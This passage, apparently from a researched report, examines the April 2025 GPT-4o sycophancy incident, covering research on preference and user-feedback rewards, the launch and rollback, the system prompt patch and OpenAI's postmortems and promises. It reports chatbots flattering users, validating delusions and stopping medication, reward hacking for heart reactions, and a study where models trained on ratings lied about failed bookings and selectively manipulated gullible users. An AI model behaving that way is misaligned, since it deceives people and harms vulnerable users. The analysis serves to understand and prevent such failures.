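Training on these preferences had mixed results. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The researchers showed that human preferences can push models towards agreement, which developers needed to watch for, but not that every model trained on them would become more sycophantic.

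More recent evidence suggests that this pressure varies greatly with who does the rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) calculated, for three datasets, how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in data from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries). In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and agreement often won when the user was right, which isn't sycophancy.

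The results were worse when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The gap was then 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, like Chatbot Arena's votes, come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and his co-authors had conjectured that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, since users may reward answers that share their own misconceptions. The Chatbot Arena result fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

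### Experiments with user reactions as a reward

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's thumbs signal is Meta's use of "love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying the weight given to love while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tested each version on real users with at least a million prompts.

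| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it repeatedly mid-conversation. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

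Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the reactions of very few people changed how the model responded to everyone. The love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so accuracy depended on other signals. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and they trained for the three goals on separate sets of prompts, so their weights don't fit directly into the formula above. But they did show the trade-off in a real product, where increasing the weight on approval raised approval and lowered helpfulness.

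Another team had similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving engaging chatbots in public use, people tended to skip the rating when the model asked an early clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. It decided to use predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

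Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen if a company trained a model on ratings alone, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used language models to play the users and give the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

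The model learned harmful behaviour in all four situations tested. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed to have made the booking, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down. When people were undecided about something risky, such as trying smoking, it left out the dangers.

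The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background text suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the problem, and with 2 per cent of users the difference in test scores disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged people from making the trip.

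None of this shows that GPT-4o manipulated vulnerable people in April 2025. Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they conceded that their scenario about undecided people was unrealistic. OpenAI added its ratings to a mix that still included the primary signal, and it described a general change in the model's manner. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a company could remove the obvious flattery, pass a sycophancy test and still have a model that treats a few users badly.

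### Memory and other possible causes

In its second postmortem, OpenAI said that better use of memory was one of the changes in the update. It also said that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

Later studies of other models give more reason to suspect that memory contributed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Profiles based on a user's history were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points and a range of 0.3 points for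 Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase came from information about the user and not just from extra text. The effect was also weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. All the users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how much memory affects real ChatGPT conversations. But they make it plausible that GPT-4o was more sycophantic to people with detailed ChatGPT memories than to people without them. OpenAI could have checked this by comparing the two groups, but neither post includes that comparison.

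Training can also make a model sycophantic without any user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Another model wrote the scoring instructions and included a rule to reward answers that "validate their views", although its own brief didn't mention sycophancy. Across 20 qualities, models rewarded for a quality agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models rewarded for its opposite. The difference was small, even though the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to cause trouble. But OpenAI also intended the April update to make GPT-4o's personality "more intuitive and effective", and it didn't say how it scored personality during training.

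Some of the tendency probably predates post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, from the first stage of training to release, by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence suggesting an answer. Even models with no post-training moved towards the suggested answer, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

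Post-training, by contrast, made models more likely to back down in conversation. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without post-training mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often. The April update involved new post-training, so the study supports OpenAI's decision to look for the cause there. It can't identify the cause, though, because it tested much smaller models on exam-style questions.

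### What OpenAI left out of its account

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals in either post, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far the thumbs signal shifted the total reward. It also didn't say what the primary signal measured, how many ratings it had used, or whether they came disproportionately from certain kinds of users or conversations.

OpenAI reported no ablations either, which are experiments in which developers retrain a model with one change left out. If removing the thumbs signal had stopped GPT-4o from flattering people, and removing the memory or data changes had made no difference, that signal would have been the main cause. If removing any one of the three had been enough to stop the flattery, that would have supported the theory that the changes caused it only in combination. OpenAI had tested each change alone before release, which would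 have answered part of this question if the company had also measured sycophancy.

Retraining takes time, and OpenAI published its second post only four days after it began the rollback, so calling its explanation an early assessment was reasonable and more honest than claiming certainty. But the company also published no sycophancy score for the withdrawn snapshot, although measuring one would have required no retraining. It could have given that snapshot and the restored version the same prompts and reported how often each agreed with a user who was wrong.

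## The launch and withdrawal of the April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Tuesday 29 April, it was withdrawing the update from the last users who still had it.

Users were complaining about flattery before the update arrived. On 22 April, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about a relentlessly cheerful GPT-4o that didn't push back on even the worst ideas. Crouse traced the problem to the 27 March update.

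### From Friday's launch to Tuesday's notice

Altman announced the new version on X on Friday: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality." Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called it "super engaging". He also said it was the fastest update OpenAI had ever shipped for the main GPT-4o line, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

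The same day, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "yeah it glazes too much" and promised a fix, in a message reproduced in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025). "Glaze" is slang for praising someone excessively. Altman therefore knew about the flattery within hours of announcing the update, but he treated it as something to adjust rather than a reason to withdraw the model.

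Complaints and screenshots spread over the weekend while OpenAI monitored usage and feedback. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and more during the week. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an older version. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday, Altman said that free users had the older version and that paying users would get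 it later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation that night.

The restored version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI staff called the withdrawn model HH and the restored one GG. GG was the update from late March, so Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates also applied to it. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. When the company described GG as "more balanced", it was comparing it with HH, not saying that it was free of sycophancy.

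### Did OpenAI announce the update?

In its second postmortem, OpenAI said it "didn’t proactively announce" the update because it had expected a fairly subtle change. But Altman had announced it on X, and OpenAI's Model Release Notes have an entry dated 25 April. The entry mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

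The date on the entry doesn't prove when users could first read it, because OpenAI sometimes edits old entries. The one dated 29 April, for example, now links to the postmortem of 2 May. Press reports are better evidence. On 25 April, Neowin wrote that OpenAI had not yet shared an official change log. The original 26 April version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) repeats several of the entry's phrases, though it complains that there was no proper changelog. OpenAI therefore probably published the entry late on 25 April or on 26 April. Two days later, BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quoted it in full and still asked how OpenAI had improved the model and what objective tests supported the claim.

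OpenAI was a little hard on itself about the announcement. Altman had posted about the update by the time the rollout was complete, although people who received the new version on Thursday had no notice. The company only partly explained the change in behaviour, because the phrase "more proactive" did not indicate that the model would start praising bad ideas. It published no test results. Neowin reported that OpenAI was not sharing new benchmark scores because the improvements were harder to quantify.

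Outsiders may not have been able to run systematic tests either. Neowin reported that developers could not yet use the new version through the API, but The Decoder wrote that the chatgpt-4o-latest label still pointed to the newest model in ChatGPT.

### What the model said to users

Most of the evidence about individual answers comes from screenshots that users posted. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and even a genuine one may leave out earlier messages, custom instructions or stored memories that affected the reply. Some of the best-known examples are much better supported than others.

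In one message to GPT-4o, the writer said they had stopped taking their medication and had left their family, who they said were responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. GPT-4o replied "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly", according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy*. The message was a test of the model by @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI, and VentureBeat called it an example prompt. Some later reports treated it as a real disclosure, including PC Gamer, which described a user who had told the model about stopping their medication.

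Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge typed in the same text and got a more measured answer. This suggests that GPT-4o didn't respond to everyone as it did in the screenshot. It doesn't show that the screenshot was fake, since answers vary between attempts and accounts.

A second report about medication would be more serious if true. A Reddit user said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication and had written, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." The evidence is weaker because Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, gives only the user's account. OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

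In one of the least harmful examples, and the easiest to check, a Reddit user asked GPT-4o about a business that would sell "shit on a stick" as a joke present. GPT-4o called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Willison, who quoted the reply at length, noted that the user had also shared the prompt, so other people could try it, at least until the rollback.

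Several users reported that the model encouraged religious delusions. Del Valle quoted an exchange in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o answered, "You're stepping into something very big". A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, lists a popular Reddit post whose author complained that the model had accepted them as a prophet in fewer than six messages. If these reports came from different people, they support each other, but neither shows how often the model did this.

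OpenAI didn't confirm any of these exchanges. It did admit to the general pattern, and that admission is stronger evidence than any single screenshot.

### The system prompt patch

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt it changed on Sunday night. Outsiders can sometimes extract such prompts by tricking the model into repeating its instructions. Willison asked whether anyone had copies from before and after the change, and @elder_plinius, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to ignore their restrictions), did. Willison (2025) then published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

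The old prompt instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and to "Try to match the user’s vibe". OpenAI replaced this passage with an instruction to be warm but honest, which included the words "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

At first, the change seemed to both explain and fix the problem. McLaughlin posted that OpenAI had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". On 30 April, Willison wrote that he had decided to believe that removing the line about the user's vibe was part of the fix, since OpenAI had not denied it. He later added a correction to his earlier post. OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

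In its 2 May account, OpenAI blamed training and described the new prompt as a quick way to limit the damage. This is hard to reconcile with McLaughlin's post. He may have been describing an early theory, or an additional effect of the prompt that OpenAI later thought too small to mention.

A new prompt could only soften the fault because it left the model's weights unchanged. Instructions change how likely particular answers are, but the tendencies the model learned in training remain. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued during the rollback that a company can't simply switch off sycophancy once a model has learned it in training.

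A calculation with invented numbers shows how much flattery might remain. Suppose training has raised the share of flattering answers from 20 to 80 per cent, which makes the odds four to one in favour of flattery. An instruction that divides those odds by four makes them one to one, so half of all answers are still flattering, compared with a fifth before the update.

The wording of an instruction also limits its effect. A model might follow a rule against flattery by leaving out compliments, yet still agree with a user who believes their family is sending radio signals. A stricter rule, such as one to challenge every claim, would make the model tiresome for users who were right.

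Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, discussed this problem in a question-and-answer session on Reddit just after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she considered system prompts too blunt a tool for getting a model to disagree gracefully. She also recalled that early attempts to reduce hallucinations had produced models that hedged compulsively. OpenAI preferred to teach tactful disagreement in training, which takes longer, but it could apply the patch overnight while it prepared the rollback.

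### The decision to launch

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. However, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. In its second postmortem, OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

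For their New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They reported that engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said HH stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

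The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said HH had seemed off to the team because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The Times account describes a more specific warning than OpenAI did. The company said that people had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that it "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some experts were more worried about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the Times account is right, some testers had identified sycophancy by name, and OpenAI's description of their objections as "subjective" understates what it knew.

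### Retention as a measure of success

The A/B results also depended on what OpenAI chose to count. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. He said this was "controversial at the time" because researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

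OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice. She said the company wanted ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals", and that it paid attention to whether they returned because that showed the product was "useful enough to come back to".

Her argument is reasonable for many uses. Someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet will probably return, but so may someone who enjoys the flattery, and the return rate doesn't separate the two. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but doesn't mention daily returns, so readers couldn't tell from it that retention had counted in HH's favour. The reporting doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI set out to increase retention through flattery.

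The company also had some reason not to treat every extra visit as a success. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. That month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

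The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company didn't take up the idea until months later.

Retention remained a goal after the rollback. According to four employees, Turley told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The memo can't explain the decision made in April, since it came months later.

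### Why the tests missed the problem

OpenAI's tests failed in different ways for the two kinds of bad behaviour. Ordinary flattery was common, and many users noticed it within hours. It probably counted in the update's favour in the A/B test, because people liked the answers. A compliment may please someone comparing two replies but annoy the same person when it appears in every reply for a week. OpenAI came close to this explanation when it said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

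The people who complained on social media were also not typical of all users. Many others may have enjoyed the new tone or not noticed it. The good A/B results and the angry posts could therefore both have been accurate, but neither measured whether the model gave honest advice.

Dangerous answers were presumably much rarer, and an average can hide them almost completely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI tests two versions in 100,000 conversations each and every user gives a rating. In ordinary conversations, the old version gets a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time and the new one 84 per cent. The old version validates a delusion once in 20,000 conversations and the new one once in 2,000.

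| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that validate a delusion | 5 | 50 |
| Overall approval if every affected user gives a thumbs-down | 80.00% | 83.96% |
| Overall approval if every affected user gives a thumbs-up | 80.00% | 84.01% |

The new version is ten times as likely to validate a delusion, but it wins by about four percentage points whether or not all 50 affected users object. They may well approve, since a person who believes they are a prophet may be delighted with a chatbot that agrees. In that case, the harmful answers slightly improve the new version's score.

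A larger test would not solve this problem. It would measure the average more precisely, but dangerous answers would still make up the same tiny share of the results. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week after launch, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 250,000 conversations each week that validated a delusion.

OpenAI staff could have found such cases by searching users' conversations. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, and that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

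A dedicated test would have been far more sensitive. Suppose that in the invented example one conversation in 200 involves a delusion. The new version then validates 10 per cent of those delusions and the old version 1 per cent. If OpenAI gave both models 200 prompts in which a user describes a delusion, it could expect about 20 bad answers from the new version and two from the old. That difference would be obvious, and the company could find it before any user saw the model.

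OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but had not yet made this work part of its release process. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a post in which Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, welcomed its frankness about the missing sycophancy test. OpenAI had already begun work on sycophancy tests, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

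## The two postmortems and what they promised

OpenAI published its first explanation of the sycophantic update on the night of 29 April 2025, and a second, much longer one on 2 May. In the first post, it admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it did not explain how the model had got through review. In the second, it disclosed for the first time that testers had had doubts and that it had no test for sycophancy, and it explained why it had launched the update anyway. It also conceded that its release notes had contained too little information.

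OpenAI took the harm more seriously in its second postmortem. On 29 April, it wrote that sycophantic answers could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". On 2 May, it called them a possible safety concern and mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Calling them a safety concern mattered because, under the review process at the time, some safety tests could stop a launch, while doubts about a model's manner only informed the decision.

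The remedies also changed. Those in the first post were mostly about training, feedback and giving users more choice, while those in the second were mostly about how OpenAI decides to launch a model and what it tells people. On 2 May, OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew its promises about selectable personalities and long-term satisfaction.

### The promises and how to check them

The two posts contain sixteen promises, counting overlapping ones once.

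| Promise | Post | OpenAI's wording | Kept if | Broken if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve behaviour at every launch | 2 May | "Explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" | OpenAI records an approval for each version | A version goes out without one |
| Let bad behaviour stop a launch | 2 May | "we commit to blocking launches" | OpenAI holds back a version over its behaviour despite good scores | OpenAI launches despite serious warning signs |
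| Test for sycophancy before deployment | 2 May | "integrating sycophancy evaluations into that process" | OpenAI reports a result for each version | A version goes out untested |
| Give spot checks more weight | 2 May | "should be valued more in final decision-making" | Testers' doubts delay or change a release | Good A/B results again override them |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | 2 May | "working to do this quickly" | OpenAI describes new tests or measures | It keeps the old ones |
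| Test more of the Model Spec | Both | "backed by strong evals" | OpenAI publishes results for more of its rules | Important rules still have no test |
| Let more users try models before launch | Both | "In some cases, we plan on introducing" an alpha phase | OpenAI invites users to test an update | It never does |
| Announce updates | 2 May | "whether “subtle” or not" | Every update has a public notice by the time users get it | One update has none |
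| Explain known limitations | 2 May | "an explanation of known limitations" | Each notice describes the update's weaknesses | A notice omits a weakness OpenAI knew about |
| Take personal advice more seriously | 2 May | "a more meaningful part of our safety work" | OpenAI adds tests or safeguards for it | It adds none |
| Value long-term satisfaction | 29 April | "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" | OpenAI explains how it measures and uses this | Training again favours quick reactions |
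| Train and instruct models against sycophancy | 29 April | "explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy" | Comparable scores improve | They get worse |
| Strengthen honesty | 29 April | "Building more guardrails" | OpenAI describes new safeguards and their effect | It adds none |
| Offer a choice of personalities | 29 April | "choose from multiple default personalities" | Users get a menu | They don't |
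| Let users correct the model as they go | 29 April | "real-time feedback to directly influence their interactions" | Feedback changes the rest of a conversation | No such feature appears |
| Seek wider public input | 29 April | "exploring new ways to incorporate broader, democratic feedback" | OpenAI consults the public and reports what changed | It never consults them |

Outsiders can check some of these promises far more easily than others. A single unannounced update would break the promise about notices, though someone would have to detect it. The promise to block launches is harder to judge because users don't see an update that OpenAI quietly cancels, so a lack of public examples doesn't prove that it never cancels one. Approvals and spot checks also happen inside the company, and the best evidence about them is likely to come from OpenAI's own reports, staff interviews or documents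 released in court.

### What the wording commits OpenAI to

OpenAI promised twice, in different terms, to announce model updates. In its list of process changes, it said it would communicate about updates to ChatGPT's models "whether “subtle” or not". In the lessons at the end of the same post, it said it would "try to communicate even subtle changes that can meaningfully change how people interact" with ChatGPT. Any unannounced update would break the first promise, but under the second, OpenAI could reply that it had tried to communicate the change or hadn't expected it to matter.

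But OpenAI had misjudged the April update in this way, and a promise that depends on OpenAI's forecast would allow the same mistake again. The first wording is the fairer standard because OpenAI listed it among the things it would do.

OpenAI didn't define "updates we're making to the models". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers new weights but not new instructions or a shorter thinking time. But ten days later, OpenAI published a separate release note for its edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, which supports a broader reading. The company also didn't say how early a notice must appear, but "proactively" can hardly mean after users have discovered the change.

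The promise about limitations applies only "when we announce" an update, so a silent update would break only the promise about notices. OpenAI soon published some short descriptions of limitations. On 7 June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch, and that the mode still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. A week later, it warned that improved search might give longer answers. It also reminded users that ChatGPT "may still make occasional mistakes", which is true of every version, so users learned nothing about the update from it.

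OpenAI knew before launch that some expert testers found the new model's behaviour slightly off. It had no sycophancy score to publish, but in April it could have included a sentence about the testers' finding, which would have told users what to watch for.

OpenAI also made its promise about blocking launches in a weaker and a stronger form. It said it would "formally consider" hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, which leaves it free to consider a problem and launch anyway. It then committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Those were almost exactly the circumstances of the April decision. However, OpenAI didn't say how serious a problem must be to block a launch or who makes the final decision, and it gave testers no veto. It did make clear that routine updates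 count as launches, since it called the April update a launch and wrote that there was "no such thing as a “small” launch".

OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy, but it set no pass mark and did not promise to publish the scores. It could meet this commitment by testing every update and keeping the results to itself.

The alpha phase is the hardest promise to hold OpenAI to, because the company only planned to use one "in some cases". The people who opt in may also differ from ordinary users. Enthusiasts might notice a change of tone quickly, as they did in April, but people in distress may be less likely to sign up or to report that a comforting answer was bad for them.

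OpenAI did not promise in either post to publish a safety report for each update or to extend its system cards to smaller launches. Readers have good reason to want test results for each version, but OpenAI could announce an update, explain its limitations and keep every promise in the table without publishing any.

### How people responded

Willison called the first post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem, the report a software company writes after its service fails. He also expected ChatGPT users to get proper release notes at last. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison and credited the company for its transparency. The comparison fits OpenAI's account of events better than its list of repairs. Outage reports often set a deadline and name a person responsible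 for each repair, but OpenAI did neither.

A user on OpenAI's developer forum, posting in a thread about the first post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, asked when people would understand the day-to-day differences in the model and complained that "A twitter post is not sufficient". OpenAI largely conceded this point on 2 May. The user also accused the company, without offering evidence, of deliberately flattering people to make them depend on ChatGPT and pay for it.

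Former OpenAI staff welcomed the second post but wanted more. Steven Adler, who had praised the company's frankness about the missing sycophancy test, hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec, whereas OpenAI had promised only to improve its confidence in areas it wasn't yet covering. Ryan Lowe was glad the company had explained what happened, but thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, wanted user reactions kept out of the reward entirely. He argued that a model rewarded for solving maths problems may learn to cheat at maths, but one rewarded for pleasing people will learn to manipulate them.

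Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also thanked OpenAI for the disclosure, but he thought it had learned too narrow a lesson. He argued that if the company adds a test for sycophancy only after a sycophantic launch, the next unfamiliar fault will get through too. He wanted staff to list likely failures in advance and write tests for them. He also wanted expert testers to have a veto, so that OpenAI could not launch a model that seemed wrong until it had at least found out why. He accepted that the promise to block launches gave them something close to a veto.

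Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI had never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The company said it would revise how it used feedback and improve its tests, which left it free to keep a signal it suspected of making the problem worse. Keeping the ratings could be reasonable, since they also expose real failures, but the new tests would then need to catch the flattery the ratings may encourage.

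### The case for fixing faults quickly

OpenAI's best defence is that it corrected the fault within four days of completing the release. It came close to making this argument when it wrote "Our evals won't catch everything" and said that real-world use helps it spot changes in tone and style. More checks would also slow every update, including ones that fix faults. Quick correction worked again in June 2025, when an increase in content flags, detected by automated monitoring, led OpenAI to withdraw a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it.

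This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects testing to reveal every fault, but a poor defence of the April launch. OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong, and delaying the launch a few days to find out what it was would have done little harm. The correction was quick partly because the flattery was obvious. A model that rarely praises anyone but sometimes encourages a delusion would produce fewer funny screenshots, and the people most affected might not complain.

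Four days is also a generous count for OpenAI, because the March version it restored had drawn complaints about flattery too. The company promised extra checks rather than using its quick response to argue against more process.

### The promise of user control

OpenAI has kept its promise to let users choose a personality. On 7 August 2025, 100 days after the first post, it launched GPT-5 with four alternatives to the default: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd (Fortune, 2025). At first, changing the personality affected only new conversations, but from 7 November it also applied to existing ones.

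On 12 November, alongside GPT-5.1, OpenAI added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky to the menu, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In December the company added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* noted that some users had been complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

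On 17 March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality (originally called Nerd) and moved its users to the default, saying that it wanted to simplify the options and improve responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives a fuller explanation. A reward signal used to train the personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many as an average response in other styles. The habit also spread to responses for users who had never chosen Nerdy. Training a personality into the model's weights can therefore change responses for everyone.

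OpenAI has only partly delivered real-time feedback. Since November 2025, users have been able to change ChatGPT's style mid-conversation, and a shopping feature launched that month adjusts its research as users react to products. Neither is quite the general feature that the first post suggested. OpenAI has met its vaguer promise to explore democratic feedback. In September 2025, it reported that it had revised parts of the Model Spec in response to public input.

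Letting users choose ChatGPT's personality does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. The choice helps people who find compliments irritating, but someone who wants ChatGPT to confirm a delusion may pick the warmest setting. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. It cited OpenAI's estimates that, each week, 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

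An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy, and that the company can train and test the two independently. OpenAI had been less confident in August 2025, when it made GPT-5's default personality warmer with small remarks such as "Good question". In its notice of the change, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but called warmth without sycophancy "an ongoing research challenge". It defined sycophancy there as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", which is much narrower than its 2 May description, which included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A model could pass a test for excessive flattery and still do either of these.

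## GPT-4o after the rollback: removal, return and retirement

The GPT-4o that OpenAI restored at the end of April 2025 remained ChatGPT's default model until August. It was the late March version, which users had already called too flattering, and OpenAI published no sycophancy score for it at the time. OpenAI's release note on the rollback said the company was "actively working on further improvements". Its Model Release Notes list only one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5, a system prompt edit about image generation on 12 May. Either OpenAI kept the March weights, or it changed them without adding an entry.

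### How the restored version behaved

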